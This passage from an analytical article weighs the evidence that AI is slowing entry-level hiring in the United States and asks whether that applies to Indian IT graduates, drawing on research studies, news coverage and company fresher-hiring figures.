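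Studies of job postings also differ on the later period. The New York Fed researchers found that the gap had stabilized, but the Dallas Fed found that it was growing in Texas. Existing Texas companies with more exposed jobs had cut their postings by 5 to 6% by mid-2024 and 8 to 9% by early 2026.

The New York Fed researchers also found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations moved in parallel, as Iscenko and Curto Millet had. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. But this result may depend on how the data provider labels a job as junior. Lambert and Schindler used the same provider's postings but looked at the years of experience employers asked for. They found that the share of postings open to people with three years or less had fallen more in exposed occupations. An employer can also advertise a junior job and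 hire someone with five years' experience, and that loss of a junior job would appear in hiring records but not in postings.

### What each design can rule out

Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison, which includes a check on workers over 25, makes it unlikely that hiring slowed equally everywhere or that demand collapsed for everyone in exposed jobs. But it can't rule out a cause that hit beginners in office jobs hardest. Higher interest rates, remote work and weak demand for new graduates could all have done that.

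By comparing workers within companies, the Stanford team also rules out problems that affect all of a company's young workers equally. But if a bank stops hiring analysts because they work from home and nobody has time to train them, the drop in hiring would still appear in the results as an effect of AI exposure.

Putting two explanations in one model, as Lambert and Schindler did, can show which predicts the decline better, but the result depends on how well each is measured. Remote work in 2021 and 2022 is fairly easy to observe from job advertisements, while a rating of what AI could do in theory is a rough guide to how any company used it. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations in which AI was the true cause but its measure was noisy. The decline was wrongly attributed to remote work less than 5% of the time, even when the noise was as large as the signal. These simulations covered only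 random error, and the rating could also be wrong in a systematic way, for example if companies adopted AI first in only some of the occupations where it could help. Lambert and Schindler say that their results don't rule out large effects of AI and concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

Studies of actual AI use avoid the problem of theoretical ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with AI being the cause, but states that use Claude heavily probably also have a large technology industry and a lot of remote work.

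*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) comes closer to testing whether AI is the cause by following companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes computer code. Adoption reduced their hiring of junior software engineers by about 40% (0.513 log points), while their hiring of experienced engineers did not detectably fall. Juniors' share of new hires dropped from 57% to 45% in jobs that involve a lot of coding but rose from 54% to 68% in jobs that involve less. A company that was short of money or had given up on training beginners would have had little reason to hire relatively more of them for its other jobs.

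This is the hardest evidence to explain without AI. But it covers only one tool and one kind of work, and companies choose when to adopt the tool. A manager who has already decided to hire fewer junior programmers has a good reason to buy Copilot for the remaining engineers, and the purchase would then look like the cause of the cut. The programmers turned away by adopters may also have found work at companies that had not adopted Copilot. In that case, hiring would fall by 40% at the adopters but by much less, or not at all, nationwide.

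## How was the finding reported, and does it apply to engineering graduates in India?

Massenkoff and McCrory wrote that the fall in job starts "may provide some signal" of AI's early effects on employment. News reports the next day ranged from a fair summary of this to a flat statement that AI was slowing hiring. The finding matters in India because IT companies there recruit tens of thousands of engineering graduates a year, many of them for the kind of work with the highest observed exposure. But the study contains no Indian data, and the slump in Indian IT recruitment began in 2022, before companies were using language models much.

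### What news reports kept and added

The American business magazine Fortune ran the most alarming headline, which called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" "absolutely possible". Massenkoff and McCrory used the recession phrase in their study to explain what their unemployment test could detect, but they didn't estimate how likely such a recession was. In *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, Angelo (2026) supported the headline with other people's scenarios, including one from Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr.

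The article itself is more careful. Angelo gave the 14% estimate, noted that it was barely statistically significant, and quoted the study's other explanations, which were that young people who were not hired may be staying in their existing jobs, taking different ones or returning to school. But Angelo introduced that quotation by writing that some young workers were "skirting the labor market entirely", although they have jobs in two of the three explanations.

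In India, Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026) and Telangana Today's *AI impact on jobs still limited but younger hiring slows* (2026) carried nearly the same news agency story on March 6. It quotes the study's phrase "suggestive evidence" but omits the 14%, its margin of error, the other explanations and the fact that the hiring data are American. An Indian reader could easily have taken the result as a worldwide one. The agency's text gives no cause for the slowdown, but Rediff added a summary at the top saying that AI is "slowing down hiring for younger workers".

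Upstox, an Indian stockbroking platform with a news page, went furthest beyond the study. Gaurav (2026), in *The first AI casualty may be entry-level hiring*, identified the data as American but gave the 14% figure without mentioning that it was only weakly significant. Gaurav also attributed to the researchers the idea that employers may be using AI to automate routine tasks that beginners used to do. That's a reasonable hypothesis, and the Stanford team has proposed something similar, but Massenkoff and McCrory didn't offer it. Gaurav left out the three explanations they did offer.

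| Report | Gives the 14% | Mentions weak significance | Gives other explanations | Adds a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelo (Fortune) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rediff | No | Only as "suggestive evidence" | No | In the summary |
| Telangana Today | No | Only as "suggestive evidence" | No | No |
| Gaurav (Upstox) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Anthropic's interest and its chief executive's forecast

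Anthropic sells the product whose effects it was studying. Angelo anticipated the objection that the company was promoting its own business and replied that many other people were describing similar scenarios, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A better defense is that the main results did little to promote Claude, since they showed no clear rise in unemployment and limited use of Claude even in computing work. The hiring data also come from a public survey, so other economists can check that part.

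Anthropic, which published the study, also has a commercial stake in India. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) is India's largest IT services company and one of the biggest recruiters of Indian graduates. On an April 2026 call with investors, its chief operating officer said TCS was "already working significantly with Anthropic" and would soon announce a strategic partnership. According to the transcript, *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026), TCS wants to use Claude itself and to sell services built on such models.

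The March study's estimated 14% fall in hiring is weak evidence for Dario Amodei's May 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If 2% to 4% of young workers leave exposed occupations each month, employers would have to cut hiring by 55% to 71% to halve the number of young workers in those occupations in five years. That is four to five times the estimated fall. Amodei also expected unemployment to rise sharply, but it was still close to 4% when the earliest date in the forecast, May 2026, passed. The forecast runs to May 2030, so it could still come true.

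### Why Indian readers paid attention

Indian IT services companies write, test and maintain software for foreign banks, retailers and manufacturers. They have traditionally hired new graduates, known as freshers, in large batches from college campuses, trained them, and kept some in reserve until there was a project for them. Much of a fresher's early work is routine coding, testing and support. Programmers and customer service representatives top Anthropic's exposure ranking, and Indian companies employ large numbers of both.

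They also hired in bulk because of how they charged. According to Outlook Business' *India's Middle Class is the Biggest Loser in the AI Economy*, a company might bill a project as 30 people multiplied by an hourly rate:

$$\text{monthly revenue} = \text{people} \times \text{hours} \times \text{hourly rate}$$

At an invented rate of $25 an hour, 30 people working 160 hours a month each bring in $120,000 a month. If AI lets 24 people do the same work at the same rate, the company bills $96,000. It needs fewer freshers, but it loses a fifth of its revenue. Under a fixed-price contract, it could keep the revenue and pay six fewer salaries, at least until the client negotiated a lower price.

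On the April call, an analyst asked whether TCS was losing revenue because it passed productivity gains on to its clients. Chief executive K Krithivasan said the analyst had described the structure correctly. He expected traditional revenue to taper off and AI revenue to more than replace it, but wouldn't predict how long this would take.

Ravi Pokharna, executive director of the Pahle India Foundation, made the fullest Indian argument from the American findings in *AI and the vanishing first job* (2026), published in The Pioneer, an Indian newspaper. Pokharna wrote that "the layoffs may not come, but the offer letters may come more slowly". Pokharna argues that a company accepts a fresher's low output at first because the fresher will later do more valuable work. If AI lets existing developers work faster and handles most routine customer queries, the company needs fewer beginners for the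 same output and can stop recruiting them without dismissing anyone.

Pokharna accepts that most Indian workers are in little danger from AI. Agriculture employs 43% of them, and construction, retail and transport employ another 30%. But young graduates have depended on IT and business services for their first formal jobs, and AI now does some of the core tasks in those industries. Pokharna cites official figures showing graduate unemployment of 11.2%, compared with 3.1% for the whole workforce.

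The reasoning is plausible, but Pokharna concludes that there is a "structural decline in fresher hiring" without giving a count of fresher hiring. The article also calls the American slowdown measurable, which is too firm for a barely significant estimate. Some of the other evidence predates AI. Entry-level IT pay had stagnated for over a decade, and the TeamLease figures in Outlook Business put the lower end at 350,000 rupees a year in 2015 and 380,000 in 2024. That 9% rise over nine years suggests that India had more engineering graduates than good openings well before ChatGPT.

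Telecomlive's *AI not cutting jobs yet, but entry-level hiring shows signs of slowdown*, a short item on the March study, noted that Indian IT services firms were still hiring on campus. This doesn't refute Pokharna, because a company can recruit at the same colleges but hire fewer students.

### How many freshers the largest companies hire

TCS hired more than 100,000 people from campuses in the year to March 2022, according to SightsIn Plus' *TCS announces salary hike from April 1* (2022). The staffing firm Xpheno estimates that the whole IT sector hired 600,000 freshers that year and about 120,000 in the year to March 2025, a drop of 80%. Business Today (2026) reported these estimates in March, when Xpheno expected the year then ending to be only slightly better.

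India produces about 1.5 million engineering graduates a year, according to a TeamLease executive in Storyboard18's *The AI talent tilt*. IT companies' intake of freshers fell from the equivalent of 40% of a graduating class at its peak to 8% in the year to March 2025. Some freshers are not engineers and some graduated in earlier years, but the loss of openings was clearly very large.

Campus recruitment then partly recovered. Rediff's *Freshers Back in Demand At IT Majors* (2025) described companies returning to campuses in the year to March 2026 after a two-year lull. The figures below come mainly from company executives and stock exchange filings.

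| Company | Freshers, year to March 2026 | Freshers, year to March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | 44,000 | About 40,000 planned; 10,000 joined from July to September |
| Infosys | More than 20,000 | 20,000 planned; 4,000 joined from April to June |
| HCLTech | 1,712 from January to March | 7,192 joined from April to September |
| Wipro | 7,500 to 8,000 expected, reduced from 10,000 | |

Telecomlive's *As TCS headcount falls by 23,000-plus, HR head 'clarifies'* gives the annual figures from TCS's head of human resources. Business Today's *TCS fresher hiring hits 25,000 in FY27, more depends on demand* (2026) reported that the company had made 25,000 offers for FY27 by April 2026, and that Krithivasan said clearer demand would lead to more. Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026) gives the number who joined in the September quarter.

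Infosys's finance chief confirmed its annual figures in Outlook Business' *Infosys Plans to Hire 20,000 Freshers in FY27*, and its chief executive gave the number for the June quarter in People Matters' *After salary hikes, Infosys reaffirms plan to hire 20,000 freshers in FY27*. HCLTech's numbers come from a filing summarized in Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

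TCS hired 44,000 freshers in the latest full year, less than half as many as in its peak year. That is still a very large intake for a shrinking company. Its headcount fell by 23,460 over the same 12 months, so at least 67,460 people must have left, and more if TCS also hired experienced staff. Changes in total headcount are therefore a poor guide to a graduate's chances of being hired.

Headcount at India's five largest IT companies (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) has been volatile. They added 12,718 people in the year to March 2025 and lost 6,981 the following year, according to HFS Research. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reported that they then added 16,055 between April and September 2026. TCS grew by 13,537 and HCLTech by 3,158 in those six months, so the other three must have shrunk by a combined 640.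 Experts quoted in Das's *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (2026) cautioned that the increase didn't necessarily mean steady demand had returned.

An offer can also take months to become a job, or never become one. One student told Business Today that Wipro sent a letter of intent in May 2025 with a joining date in August, then postponed the date by seven months. Nearly 1,000 candidates were waiting for joining letters from Tech Mahindra. The president of NITES, an IT workers' union, said companies announce hiring numbers at the start of the year to reassure investors, and that not all of them turn into jobs. A count of offers would have included these graduates months earlier than a survey of job starts, which would record them only once they began work.

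In late October, CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reported that India's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer fresh graduates as AI changed the skills they wanted. Industry experts told the Singapore broadcaster that this could lead to a shortage of experienced workers later on. "Far fewer" is accurate compared with 2022, but two weeks before the CNA report, HCLTech said it had hired 6,136 fresh graduates in the September quarter, almost six times as many as in the June quarter. Part of that increase is probably seasonal, since students graduate in the summer, but HCLTech doesn't seem to have given up on hiring beginners.

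Advertised openings look worse. According to Outlook Business, Xpheno counted 10,000 openings for technology workers with up to two years' experience, down 44% in a year. Campus recruits usually get their offers through their colleges, so the count may miss many of the jobs in the table above. It probably better reflects the prospects of graduates who didn't get a campus offer and have to search for themselves.

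### The claim that AI does 37% of entry-level work

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Takes On More Than a Third of Entry-Level Work in India* reported in June 2026 that AI already performed 37% of entry-level tasks in India, compared with a global average of 33%. These figures come from a survey of 750 human resources leaders, not from measurements of the tasks. Wakefield Research conducted the survey for Cognizant and Pearson. The "global" average covers only the United States, Britain and India.

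Cognizant sells IT and AI services, and Pearson sells education and training, so both benefit if employers believe that junior work is changing fast. This doesn't make the survey dishonest, but a director at a company with at least 1,000 employees can only guess how much of its beginners' work AI does. Respondents may also disagree about whether AI did a task if, for example, a fresher has Claude draft a test and then spends an hour correcting it.

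Even if accurate, the 37% figure wouldn't measure how many freshers companies had stopped hiring. An employer could use the saved time to take on more projects, give beginners harder work or recruit fewer of them. In a white paper, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university, similarly says AI could automate routine tasks and change junior employees' responsibilities even where their jobs survive, according to Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026).

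### Does the American result carry over?

If AI has reduced the need for beginners in the United States, there are good reasons to expect some effect in India too. New engineering graduates in India do many of the same tasks as American junior programmers and support staff, often for the same American companies, and their employers have the same AI tools. But the 14% estimate uses no data on Indian employers, graduates or wages, so applying that number to India would be a guess.

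The pandemic hiring boom is another obvious explanation for the Indian decline. SightsIn Plus reported that TCS added a net 35,209 employees between January and March 2022, a quarterly record for the company. TCS (2023) reported that it added only 22,600 over the next 12 months, most of which came before ChatGPT's release. Xpheno's co-founder, Kamal Karanth, linked the drop in fresher hiring to pressure on revenue, costs and margins since the second half of 2022. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes cuts in entry-level IT jobs to both automation and over-hiring after the pandemic.

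Fewer people have been quitting, too. TCS's annual attrition rate, the share of its staff who leave, fell from 20.1% in March 2023 to 13.3% in September 2026. For a company with 600,000 employees, that means about 80,000 departures a year instead of 120,000, so TCS would need about 40,000 fewer replacements even without AI. Its yearly fresher intake fell by about 56,000 from the peak. Lower attrition could easily account for a large part of that fall, but not all of it, because experienced recruits would have filled some of the vacancies.

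The effect of foreign demand is harder to separate from that of AI. In the year to March 2026, TCS's revenue fell by 2.4% after adjusting for exchange rates, and its headcount fell by 3.9%. If headcount had fallen by the same percentage as revenue, TCS would have lost about 14,600 people, or more than 60% of the actual reduction. AI could still account for more than the remaining 40%, because it may also have lowered revenue, as in the example of 24 people doing the work of 30. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists AI's pressure on prices alongside economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension as reasons for weak demand.

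Wages make this problem worse. Business Today puts the salary bill for 10,000 freshers at around 4 billion rupees a year, or roughly $4,500 each. An AI coding tool priced at $1,200 a year would cost more than a quarter of an Indian fresher's salary, but only 1.5% of the pay of an American beginner earning $80,000. An Indian company therefore has much less reason than an American one to replace a beginner with software. Its foreign client, however, would compare the tool's price with the $48,000 a year it pays for a fresher at the invented rate of $25 an hour, which is about ten times what the fresher earns. AI may threaten Indian freshers mainly by leading clients to buy less work from India, which would show up in company accounts as weak foreign demand.

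Job starts could instead rise in India if American companies that stop hiring junior programmers send the work there, either to a firm like TCS or to their own Indian offices. TCS's shrinking revenue doesn't suggest that this is happening, but work done in a foreign company's Indian office wouldn't appear in TCS's accounts. The industry association Nasscom estimates that India's technology workforce grew by 135,000 to 5.9 million in 2026, according to HFS Research, so employers outside the big five must have been adding people while the five were cutting staff.

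The best national evidence shows employment growing in exposed occupations. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses India's official labor force survey to compare 2018–19 with 2025. The number of software, database and network professionals in paid employment rose by 2.4 million. Even the number of data entry clerks and typists, who are among the most exposed workers on Anthropic's measure, rose by 740,000. The share of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 0.6 percentage points, while the share in the least exposed fifth rose by between 1.2 and 1.6 points.

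This rules out a collapse in India's exposed occupations up to 2025, but it is a poor test of whether freshers are finding it harder to get hired. The comparison covers workers aged 15 to 59, and the seven years include the hiring boom. If an occupation grew quickly until 2022 and employers then hired fewer freshers, it could still have ended the period with more workers. Median real pay for professionals rose by 22.6%, but slower hiring of freshers could itself have raised the median.

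Ahmed and colleagues also had to rely on measures of AI exposure built elsewhere, because India has no equivalent of O\*NET. The Indian survey records occupations only in broad groups, and it changed its classification in 2021–22, so the team had to match the old codes to the new ones. An Indian programmer who maintains a foreign bank's old payment system may do quite different work from an American programmer at a start-up. It is unclear whether this makes the Indian job more or less exposed, because maintenance involves much routine work but can also depend on undocumented knowledge of one client's systems.

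### What Indian data would show

Repeating Anthropic's comparison in India would require monthly data on how many people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in each occupation. A household survey like the CPS could supply this, although payroll records would include far more new graduates. Either source would have to start before the pandemic and cover small firms and foreign companies' Indian offices as well as the five largest IT companies.

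Better announcements from employers would help, though they can't replace these records. If each large company published how many freshers joined each quarter and how many offers it had postponed or withdrawn, anyone could compare the same quarter across years. Pokharna proposes a national observatory to track hiring, wages and demand for each occupation in real time. Ahmed and colleagues call for an Indian database of occupations, tasks and skills, which would let researchers score the work freshers do in India instead of relying on American job descriptions.

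Neither would separate AI from weak foreign demand. To do that, researchers would need companies' records of individual projects, showing what the client paid, how many people worked on the project, how many were freshers and when the team began using AI. They could then compare teams that had started using AI with teams on similar projects that hadn't yet. If the teams using AI had as much work as before but fewer freshers, AI would be the likely reason. Researchers would also have to track contracts that clients cancelled or reduced because the clients had started using AI themselves, since the comparison would otherwise miss the jobs lost that way. TCS and its competitors would have to provide most of these records.
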